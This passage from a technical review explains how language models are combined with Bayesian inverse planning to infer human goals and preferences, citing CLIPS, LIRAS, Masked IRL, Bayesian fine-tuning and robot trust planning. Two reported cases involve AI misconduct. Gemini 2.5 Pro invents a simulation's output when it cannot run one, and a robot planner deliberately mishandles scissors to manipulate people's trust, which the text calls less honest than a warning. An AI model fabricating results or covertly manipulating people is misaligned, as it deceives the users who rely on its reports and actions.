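Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe CLIPS, an assistant that watches what a person does and listens to what they ask for. A planner scores the actions and a language model scores the words:

1. For each possible goal, the planner works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
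2. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of the person's actions under that plan.
3. A hand-written rule picks out the parts of the plan worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and lists the commands that the person might give.
4. The language model receives each command in symbolic form, along with examples of commands put into English. CLIPS reads off the probability of the person's actual words and averages it over the commands.
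5. CLIPS multiplies the two likelihoods by the prior, which is the same for every goal.

Here the language model estimates only how someone would phrase a given command, while the planner determines which commands would serve which goal. This is a narrower role than in GOOD, where the language model plays a person with a particular goal.

In one test problem, the person wants one of four gems and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys. CLIPS infers that the person wants the yellow gem and fetches the key needed to reach it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose β is 1 and a step off the lowest-cost route adds 2 to the cost. If the person can move in four directions, the formula gives the step along the route a probability of 0.71 and each of the other three 0.10. The person has taken two steps. Both are on the way to the yellow and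 green gems, but only the first is on the way to the blue and red ones. Reaching the yellow or blue gem requires a red key from the assistant, and reaching the green gem requires a blue key. The red gem requires one of each, so a person who wants it might ask for the red key, the blue key or both. This makes the actual request about a third as probable for the red gem as for the yellow or blue one.

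| Gem | P(steps \| gem) | P(words \| gem) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.0102 | 84% |
| Blue | 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.0014 | 11% |
| Red | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | 4% |
| Green | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1% |

The steps alone would leave yellow and green tied at 44%, and the words alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 42%. Raising β to 3 would increase the posterior for yellow from 84% to 99%. CLIPS uses 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and reweights them as the person acts. Someone who wanders about gets a lower β, so their later steps count for less.

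CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. In another problem, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. It also leaves its own actions out of the evidence, because otherwise it could infer from its own inactivity that the person's goal required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these maze problems and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. They also asked 100 people to judge the mazes.

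| Mazes | Average probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Humans | 0.67 | – |

In the household tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from instructions alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on 20 scenes. Its inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgements of 120 people.

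The advantage over using one source of evidence is convincing, because the same planner and language model produced all three sets of results. The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker evidence. GPT-4V received only the last frame of each animation and often misread it, even naming keys that weren't there, so its low score may reflect errors in reading the image more than poor reasoning about goals.

CLIPS also depends on many choices the researchers made by hand. In the mazes, for example, they assumed that picking up a key takes the person five times as much effort as it takes the robot, and that a command mentions at most three actions. CLIPS also has no good way to score a remark that isn't a command, such as "I'm never going to get through there." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used untuned language models because these gave less extreme probabilities, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the one used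 in the mazes, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

### Writing a new model for each scene

LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis) has the language model specify more of the setting. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, the instructions for a task and pictures of someone moving around a grid. The model writes the rules of the environment in a planning language, along with a settings file that lists the person's possible goals, what they can see and several guesses about how much effort each action takes. Then it identifies the contents of the grid one cell at a time. A planner computes the value of each action, the Boltzmann formula converts those values into action probabilities, and Bayes' rule uses the probabilities to infer the person's goals and preferences.

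The settings file includes a line for "temperature", the inverse of β. The prompt has the language model estimate how rational the person is and suggests 1 as the default. The form of the choice rule is therefore fixed, but the language model sets the assumed level of rationality, and a reader can see and overrule that value.

A pair of scenes shows why writing a new model each time is useful. In both, a player in a maze walks up a few squares and turns right. Gem B is on the right and needs no key. Gem A is behind two blue doors, with blue keys on both sides of the maze. If each key works only once, someone who wanted gem A would probably have started with the nearer keys on the left, so B is more likely to be the goal. If keys are reusable, the single key on the right opens both doors, and A becomes about as likely as B. People and LIRAS both changed their answers when the rule changed.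 The language models that answered directly still picked B when keys were reusable, with GPT-4o rating B at 80 out of 100 and A at 5.

Across 235 scenes, LIRAS mostly matched human judgements better than o3, then OpenAI's reasoning model, did. The last column shows the results when Gemini worked out the answer itself from the environment and settings it had written for LIRAS.

| Correlation with human judgements | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini with its own written model |
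|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: what a student believes | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: what the student wants | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: cost of crossing terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Maze: ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Maze: keys open other colours | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
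| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

In the mazes, the average answers from two halves of the participants correlated at between 0.73 and 0.80, so LIRAS had little room to improve. The last column shows that Gemini could describe a situation well enough for a planner to solve it, but could not draw the right conclusion from its own description. For a small model, at least, most of the benefit comes from the explicit calculation.

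o3 matched people better on three of the nine measures, and it is no longer a leading model. Newer models might close the remaining gaps, although GPT-5.4 still scored at chance on the goal questions in MMToM-QA. LIRAS is also limited to grids, and its instructions have to list every action a person can take.

### What matters in a demonstration

Combining a written choice rule with a language model also works for reward learning. For example, someone might guide a robot arm by hand so that it carries a mug in a curve past a person and a laptop. They may have wanted to keep the mug away from the laptop, to keep it near the person, or both. The Boltzmann formula, applied here to whole paths, cannot distinguish between explanations that fit the path equally well.

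*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) keeps this rule and uses GPT-4o to narrow down the explanations for a demonstration. Each moment is represented by 19 numbers, such as the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks the numbers that matter. During training, the system randomly changes the unmarked numbers and penalises the reward function if its output changes. The marks work like a prior, because they favour some reward functions over others before the demonstration is considered. A person can read and correct the marks, but not the reward function itself, which is a neural network.

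If the instruction is only "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76% of the time.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an older method that used the instruction only as an extra input, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot from two experts who followed assigned preferences. In this test, the gap between the chosen path and the best available one was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the older method.

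With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With clarified versions of vague instructions, it missed 12% of the relevant ones. The system still worked despite these errors because an unmarked number adds a penalty but stays in the data. A version that deleted unmarked numbers worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's.

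*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write the whole reward function as Python code. The system scores each program by how well it separates an expert's behaviour from other behaviour, then shows the model the cases the program got wrong and asks for a better version. On a set of simple grid tasks, GRACE did at least as well with eight expert demonstrations per task as an older method did with 2,000. Its rewards were less effective for a simulated humanoid body, whose state takes a long list of numbers to describe. The reward program shows what the system has inferred the expert values. The experts in the grid tasks were programs that solve the tasks optimally, so the results are little evidence of how well GRACE would learn from people who make mistakes.

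### A different β for every comparison

To lower β for biased choices in chatbot training, Horter and colleagues first estimate the probability D that a choice between two answers reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which gives a choice with D = 0.3 a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 a β of 0.05. The formula therefore comes close to keeping some comparisons and discarding the rest.

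A language model estimates D, using a different method for each dataset. For a set of 205 questions, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored how likely each choice was to reflect a bias. For a larger set of about 29,000, the much smaller Mistral-7B judged which of two answers was more biased. Horter and colleagues presented the answers in both orders and converted the model's token probabilities into D. Mistral consistently got some kinds of bias backwards, so they used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to identify which scores to reverse. After this correction, Mistral identified the more biased answer 82% of the time.

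The researchers simulated the annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger set, a model trained with the varying β chose the correct answer in 67.6% of test cases, up from 42.4% before training. With any fixed β, the figure was about 1.7%.

The formula implies that every fixed value of β fails. If three out of four labels favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward is higher for that answer, and changing β changes only the size of the difference. If β varies between choices, one correct choice with β = 0.95 outweighs three biased ones with β = 0.05 each, so the learned preference reverses.

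The gain in accuracy comes mainly from the judge's ability to recognise the biased answer. For the 21 kinds of bias that Mistral identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For the four kinds where Mistral performed close to chance, accuracy rose by one point at most. The study compared the varying β with fixed and random values, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, so it's unclear how much the Boltzmann formula contributes.

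With real annotators, a judge could also mistake an unusual preference for a biased one, because many preferences, unlike the puzzles in these datasets, have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people explicitly chose risks paternalism. They defend the method by saying they apply it only to biases that psychologists have documented for many years.

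### Explicit and implicit assumptions about rationality

Both these systems and those that take the whole likelihood from a language model assume something about how reliably people pursue what they want. They differ in how easily someone can find and change that assumption.

| System | Where the assumption about rationality is | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | In a network trained on a planner's actions | Retrain the network on different actions |
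| AutoToM | In the language model and the wording of its prompts | Reword the prompts and measure what happens |
| NIPE | In one value of β | Change the number |
| CLIPS | In a range of values of β, plus hand-written rules about speech | Change the range or the rules |
| LIRAS | In a temperature that the language model writes for each scene | Edit the line |
| Horter and colleagues | In a β that depends on a language model's judgement of bias | Change the threshold or the judge |

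An explicit β lets designers test how much a conclusion depends on it. In the gem example, the answer is yellow whether β is 1 or 3, but the confidence rises from 84% to 99%. An assistant that acts only when it is 95% sure would therefore act when β is 3 but not when β is 1. Its designers could discover this by changing β, which they couldn't do with BIP-ALM or AutoToM because neither has an explicit β.

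Using a language model to translate the situation adds a new source of error. Bayes' rule treats the translation as certain, so the posterior doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong. NIPE and LIRAS both reject code that fails to run, but code containing a wrong rule can still run. If GPT-3.5 had turned "a different colour" into "the same colour", for example, NIPE's program would still have run and produced an equally precise answer. LIRAS keeps only one working version per scene, because Ying and colleagues saw little difference between versions. Comparing several versions would expose occasional mistakes, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

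The prompt for LIRAS seems to contain such a slip. In one set of costs in its example settings file, steps on white ground cost 1 and steps on black ground cost 4, except that a step to the right on white ground also costs 4. A planner would run with these costs without an error, and a person's avoidance of going right could then be explained as just saving effort. Someone who checks the file can easily spot the mistake, which is an advantage over a network's weights.

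The choice rule can be wrong even when the translation is correct. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that NIPE's formula covers random departures from the best action but not systematic ones. CLIPS allows a range of values for β, but that doesn't solve the problem. Someone who always opens the left cupboard out of habit is very consistent, so CLIPS would tend to infer a high β and a strong preference for whatever is on the left.

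The formula can also leave out something that people care about. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that when two people do something together, a model has to represent their relationship explicitly to explain how observers judge their goals and costs. A planner that counts only steps and keys would leave out the relationship, no matter how rational it assumed people to be.

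The strong results above don't rule out these problems. Most of them measure how well a system agrees with human observers, who also tend to assume that others act efficiently. The behaviour those observers judged usually came from a planner or from researchers illustrating a goal. A system can also be too confident throughout and still correlate well with people's judgments, because it ranks the possibilities much as they do.

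The language model can also write the choice rule. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, it writes short programs, and the system runs the ones that best fit an agent's past actions and combines their predictions of the next action. One program could be "open the left cupboard every morning", so the system could recognise a habit without inferring a goal to explain it. The rule would still be readable, but a program that predicts what someone will do may not identify what they want.

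## Letting the language model do the whole inference

A language model can also predict a person's next choice directly from the evidence, without a separate list of goals or a posterior that anyone can inspect. To do this well, it must accurately represent how people with given preferences behave and correctly combine several pieces of evidence. Most experiments test only the second ability, because their simulated people follow a rule the researchers chose.

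### The flight-recommendation task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated 624 travellers who each choose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Every flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each traveller has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and always picks the flight with the highest value:

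value of a flight = sum over the four features of weight × feature

A negative weight on price, for example, means the traveller likes cheap flights. In each round, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the traveller chose. Qiu and colleagues measured what the assistant had learned by having it predict choices from 100 new sets of flights.

The task simplifies one from Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, where people asked for flights in their own words. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive reveals that the airline matters to them. Lin and colleagues' explicit Bayesian model used both the wording and the flight itself, and was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify the flight. Qiu and colleagues removed the wording, so their assistant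 sees only choices.

Their Bayesian assistant gives all 624 sets of weights the same prior probability. The likelihood for a set of weights is 1 if the chosen flight has the highest value under those weights and 0 if it doesn't, which is the Boltzmann formula with an infinite β. Each choice eliminates the sets of weights that contradict it. The assistant averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight with the highest value under that average.

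Suppose only duration and price matter, and Ana chooses a short, expensive flight (duration 0.2, price 0.8) over a long, cheap one (duration 0.8, price 0.2). Her choice rules out 10 of the 24 possible pairs of weights. The other 14 average −0.36 for duration and +0.36 for price, so the assistant concludes that she likes high prices as much as short flights. Most people would guess that she put up with the price, but the assistant's prior makes a taste for high prices as likely as a taste for low ones.

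| Accuracy on new sets of flights | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round, and Gemma did no better with chain-of-thought or with 30 rounds instead of five. When Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian assistant's posterior into the prompt, Gemma's recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so part of its difficulty was in using preferences rather than inferring them.

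Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a common shortcut of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro indeed rated preferences for cheap, short and early flights as the most likely. Gemma's recommendations were less accurate for travellers whose preferences were further from its initial beliefs, the people who most needed it to learn from their choices.

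### Training on a Bayesian model's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models on 6,240 conversations in which the Bayesian assistant made the recommendations. They trained other copies on an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. The results for Gemma were typical:

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
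|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian assistant) |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong, especially in early rounds. Random mistakes don't have this effect; Gemma reached only 45% when 40% of the oracle's recommendations were random errors. The Bayesian guesses probably work better because they follow from evidence the model has, whereas the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed.

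The gains carried over to tasks the models had not been trained on. The hotel task, which has four numerical features, closely resembles the flight task. The shopping task is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products, and the simulated customer might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. But the model still has to infer a fixed preference from repeated choices, so the transfer is between tasks of the same form.

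The models also predicted the flight choices of 500 real people, who had first rated how much they cared about each feature. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, so the trained models and the Bayesian assistant were less accurate than for simulated travellers. The untrained models were more accurate for real people, with Gemma reaching about 60% instead of 37%, because most people do prefer cheap flights. Unlike the trained models, they did not improve from round to round, but the models trained on Bayesian guesses were more accurate than the untrained ones in only some model families.

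With real people, the trained models were also more accurate than the Bayesian assistant that had taught them. Qiu and colleagues see this as evidence that language models handle noise better than symbolic models. But the comparison is unfair to explicit inference because this assistant's likelihood allows no mistakes, so one careless choice permanently rules out a person's true weights. A Bayesian assistant with a finite β and a prior that favours low prices would be a stronger baseline. The result shows how much a bad likelihood reduces accuracy, but not whether explicit inference with a reasonable likelihood would be more accurate than the trained models.

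### Recommendations, probabilities and beliefs

A model can copy a Bayesian assistant's recommendations without holding similar beliefs about the traveller. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested for this in the same trained models. They compared each model with the Bayesian assistant on its best recommendation, its probabilities for the three flights, and its beliefs about the traveller's weights. They estimated those beliefs by training simple classifiers on the model's internal state. Divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ.

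| Gemma compared with the Bayesian assistant | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same best recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Divergence of flight probabilities, same recommendation | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Divergence of flight probabilities, different recommendation | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Divergence of beliefs before the last recommendation | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Both models' recommendations respond to evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference, and accuracy fell when three of the traveller's choices were random. The model trained on Bayesian guesses also gave probabilities fairly close to the assistant's. When the two disagreed, the model gave an average of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. But both models put more of their probability on one flight than the assistant did, so Tsvilodub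 and colleagues set β to 4 in the assistant's choice between flights for this comparison. A system that used the models' raw probabilities to decide whether to ask another question would tend to ask too rarely.

Both models contained approximately Bayesian beliefs, but that doesn't prove they used them. The researchers therefore overwrote part of each model's internal state with a pattern typical of some strong preference, such as one for short flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on Bayesian guesses passed 77% of the time. The other passed 52% of the time, which is close to chance. With the first model's patterns it still passed only 61% of the time, so its beliefs were worse and it also used them less.

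Feeding the decoded beliefs into the explicit formula directly measures how much the models lose by doing the last step themselves. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so most of the remaining error was in its beliefs. For the model trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. The Bayesian training therefore taught an approximation of the whole calculation, although the beliefs were spread over many layers and words and only partly influenced the recommendation.

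### Updating beliefs without special training

Older general-purpose models revised their beliefs poorly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o quiz questions and maths problems with various kinds of evidence in the prompt, and compared the models' stated confidence. Good evidence raised their confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence, which should have had no effect, lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. On maths problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did better with misleading evidence on these problems, as its confidence fell from 92% to 88%.

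The comparison doesn't strictly test Bayes' rule, because each figure is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the evidence could change that answer. Still, a model that reacts this way to irrelevant text could treat a passing remark as evidence about what someone wants.

Models that reason before answering are much better at the calculation. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, giving each model the prior, the exact likelihood formulas and some experimental results. After one experiment, the correct posterior for the leading protein was 96.7%. Gemma-4-31B answered 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. Without reasoning, every model tested ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than an ideal Bayesian experimenter, whereas Gemma matched the ideal experimenter when it reasoned.

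In a harder version, the likelihood had no exact solution and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, so it made up the output and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 27%.

These results remove an old objection to letting a language model do the whole inference, which is that it can't combine evidence. They show much less about whether it can infer human goals, because the prompt supplied the likelihood. When the evidence is someone opening a cupboard, the model has to supply the likelihood itself, and any error in it would carry into the posterior even if the arithmetic were flawless.

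### Teaching a model to write down its beliefs

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a Bayesian agent that chooses its own questions. In their film task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes. The agent asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, choosing each pair by expected information gain, and then recommends one of 40 other films. The agent's likelihood is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 10, and it approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight.

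One version of the student learned only the agent's questions and recommendations. Another also learned to write out the estimated weights after each answer and a score for every film before making a recommendation.

| | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and written beliefs | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the user's best film | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Solved all three hidden logic circuits | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
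| Average attempts to guess a secret word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing beliefs made little difference for circuits, where the answers to the questions already make up most of the solution. It made a large difference for films, where the model has to work out weights from comparisons and apply them to films the user has not seen. When the researchers applied the Bayesian calculation to the conversations of the students that learned only actions, it recovered much of the agent's success, so those students had gathered much of the necessary information.

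The student with written beliefs scored 90.0 on the benchmark's own metric, which gives credit for recommending a good film even if it isn't the best, compared with 84.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's published results. However, students trained on two of the tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. Together with Qiu and colleagues' results, this suggests that such training carries over to new products but not to a new kind of problem. The evidence is also limited because all the simulated users answered without mistakes and each version was trained only once.

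### When the explicit calculation is worth its cost

As models have improved, there is less reason to keep the calculation outside them. BED-LLM easily beat ordinary prompting at twenty questions with GPT-4o. Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer open reasoning models, using a single prompt that told the model to list possible animals, estimate the information gain of several questions and ask the best one. This matched BED-LLM throughout and sometimes beat it. Because the prompt still describes a Bayesian procedure, the experiment shows that a model can carry it out in its own reasoning, not that the procedure is useless.

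Models may still be worse at choosing what to ask than at drawing conclusions from the answers. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that extended reasoning greatly improved how models drew conclusions from evidence but only modestly improved how they gathered it. Inferring goals from actions is another weakness, as GPT-5.4's poor direct answers on MMToM-QA showed.

The explicit method needs many more calls to the language model. As an illustration, take ten possible goals and five observed acts:

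| Method | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|
| Ask for the goal directly | 1 |
| Score each act under each goal | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Also choose the next question from ten candidates | 10 × 10 = 100 more for each question |
| Ask a specially trained model | 1, after training |

The number of calls exaggerates the difference in computation. Scoring an act requires no generated text, and many acts can be scored at once, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words for one answer. Filbry and colleagues found that models kept rechecking a posterior for thousands of tokens after getting it right. Training small models can also be quick. Qiu and colleagues trained each of theirs in about an hour on four specialised processors. For the full flight task, however, scoring five choices under all 624 sets of weights would take 3,120 calls, while a written formula needs none.

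Explicit inference using a language model's likelihoods is most useful when the model is small or answers without reasoning, when the possible goals can be listed, and when someone needs to inspect the prior or the strength of each piece of evidence. Direct prompting is usually a better starting point when a strong reasoning model is available, the record of behaviour is short, and only the best guess matters. Neither approach helps if the model misjudges how people behave, but separate likelihoods let a designer see how strongly each action counted.

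As a compromise, Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the traveller's preference for each of the four features, which takes only four short queries, and then calculated the recommendation from the ratings. This raised untrained Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%. It lowered accuracy from 76% to 72% for Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses, because the ratings didn't capture some of what the model had learned to use directly.

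## Predicting people for robots

A robot that works beside people has to infer what they want and predict how they will respond to it. If the robot reaches for a wine glass, a person who doesn't trust it may grab the glass first, and the robot will have achieved nothing. Whether it should reach therefore depends on how much the person trusts it. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) used a language model to make such predictions for planning. They tested text-davinci-003, a variant of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion. Both models are obsolete, but the planning method works with any language model.

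### From a written scene to an action

A program first puts the scene, the history of the interaction and the action the robot is considering into words. The language model then gives a probability for each possible response or state of mind, which Zhang and Soh read from one-token answer labels. A planner combines these probabilities with the rewards:

value of an action = sum over the person's responses of P(response | history, action) × (reward + value of what follows)

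The robot takes the action with the highest value. The language model can account for the person's trust in the robot by using the history of their interaction. If the prompt records that the robot has just moved two bottles safely, the model can lower the probability that the person will step in when the robot reaches for the glass.

Suppose moving a bottle is worth 1 and moving the glass is worth 3, and the robot gets no reward for an object that the person takes over. The model predicts that the person will always let the robot take the bottle, and will let it take the glass with probability 0.4 now or 0.6 after seeing it handle the bottle. Starting with the glass has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2. Starting with the bottle has an expected value of 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so the robot moves the bottle first.

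Planning needs more accurate probabilities than goal inference does, because errors shared by every goal cancel in goal inference but not in planning. If the model's estimate of the probability that a person will step in is half the true value, the planner will overrate every action that depends on the person not stepping in.

### Comparison with purpose-built models

On each of three datasets, Zhang and Soh compared the two language models with a specialised model trained on examples of the task. The language models received no examples.

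| Dataset | What the model predicts | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | How appropriate people find a robot's action in a living room, from 1 to 5 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | How far someone trusts a robot after watching it do two tasks | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Which of three answers about a social situation is right | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

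The figures are root-mean-square error for MANNERS-DB, average absolute error for Trust-Transfer and the share of wrong answers for SocialIQA, so lower is better for all three. SocialIQA is the closest to goal inference because some of its questions are about a person's motive, such as why Tracy pressed up against Austin in a small lift.

These results are good for models with no training on the tasks, but some of the models they were compared with were weak. The specialised model for SocialIQA had only 340 million parameters, and the best human score on that dataset corresponds to an error of 0.131. On MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003 beat the specialised model only on scenes where the robot worked in a circle around itself, and did slightly worse where the robot worked in one direction. Zhang and Soh could not rule out that the language models had seen the public datasets during training.

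FLAN-T5's poor result on trust came largely from the prompt. The prompt listed the person's earlier trust ratings as questions and answers, then repeated the questions, and FLAN-T5 tended to copy the old answers. Rewording the prompt cut FLAN-T5's error from 0.211 to 0.165, while text-davinci-003's error barely changed.

Average error is a poor measure of whether a model captures disagreement between people. Fifteen people rated each MANNERS-DB scene, so Zhang and Soh could divide the entropy of a model's answers by the entropy of the human ratings. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers varied as much as people's. The ratio was 0.645 for text-davinci-003, whose answers were too narrow, and 1.281 for FLAN-T5, whose answers were too broad. (For text-davinci-003, the ratios for the two kinds of scene were 0.467 and 0.586. Both are below the overall figure, so one of the three is probably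 a misprint, but all three are below 1.) The specialised model came closest to the spread of human opinion, with a ratio of 1.159. A planner needs that spread because the few people who would object to a robot mopping near their feet may account for most of the harm it would do.

### Planning around trust

Zhang and Soh first tried the planner on a simulated task from an earlier study, in which a person and a robot clear three bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. At each turn the robot chooses an object, and the person either lets it proceed or steps in. Each object the robot removes earns between 1 and 3 points, and dropping the glass would lose 9 points. The person doesn't know that the robot never drops anything.

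In the most elaborate version, the language model also judged after each turn whether the person's trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the next prompt included that judgement. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged 6.17 points out of a possible 8, the same as the earlier study's planner, which used a custom model of trust. The simplest version with text-davinci-003 scored 6.14, so the extra step made no clear difference. Because the test used the earlier study's simulation code instead of real people, it shows that a language model can replace a custom trust model in this small problem, but not that either one describes people well.

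The second experiment had 65 participants. Each imagined washing up while a robot arm passed them a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife. A good handover scored 1 point, a bad one scored −1, and participants scored 0 if they fetched the object themselves. They didn't know that the robot always dropped the knife, which scored −10 and ended the task. The robot therefore did best if people trusted it with everything except the knife.

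The planner based on text-davinci-003 did this by having the robot deliberately offer the scissors dirty end first if the person had accepted the spatula and the whisk. Of the 20 people who saw this, 18 then fetched the knife themselves. Under a comparison plan that ignored trust, the robot passed every object as well as it could, and 14 of the 15 people who saw it hand over the scissors properly let it pass the knife too. At these rates, the robot would average −1 − 10 × 2/20 = −2 points on the last two objects if it deliberately mishandled the scissors, and 1 − 10 × 14/15 = −8.3 if it passed them properly.

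Not everyone reached that point, so the overall gain was smaller. The average score was −1.88 with the language-model plan and −4.24 with the comparison plan (p = 0.042). That test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 4.6 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The effect on behaviour is more certain, since 28% of people let the robot pass the knife under the language-model plan and 64% did under the comparison plan.

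Participants watched pre-recorded videos and never took anything from the robot. The comparison plan also had no model of trust. The experiment therefore shows that planning around trust helps, but a hand-written rule to fumble the scissors might have worked as well. Telling people that the robot drops knives would be simpler and more honest, and Zhang and Soh leave such spoken warnings to future work.

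### Distances, shapes and missing information

Nine people let the robot pass the knife despite the language-model plan, and seven of them based this on the utensils' shapes. Five of the seven had stepped in to take the whisk. The planner treated this as a sign of distrust and had the robot offer the knife next, predicting that they would step in again. They didn't, and explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, whereas the whisk's short handle looked hard to grip. The other two had seen the robot fumble the scissors but thought the scissors were shaped differently from everything else. The model did not account for shape, so it treated evidence about one utensil as evidence about the robot in general.

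In MANNERS-DB, by contrast, the prompts contained the relevant distances, but the models misused them. Text-davinci-003 agreed with most people about carrying small objects 96% of the time, but only 56% of the time about vacuuming and 52% about mopping. On these last two tasks, it erred mostly by approving actions that most people found inappropriate, which made up more than half of the mopping actions it approved.

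Zhang and Soh found 56 vacuuming and mopping scenes in which the robot clearly invaded someone's space and text-davinci-003 approved. They asked both models directly whether the working area intruded on anyone, and both were wrong every time. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 answered 15 of the 56 correctly. In one wrong answer, it gave the nearest person's distance as 0.53 metres and the cleaning area's reach as 2 metres, but still answered that the robot would not intrude. The correct answer was "yes" in all 56 cases, so a general tendency to answer "no" could explain part of the result, but it would not explain this reasoning error.

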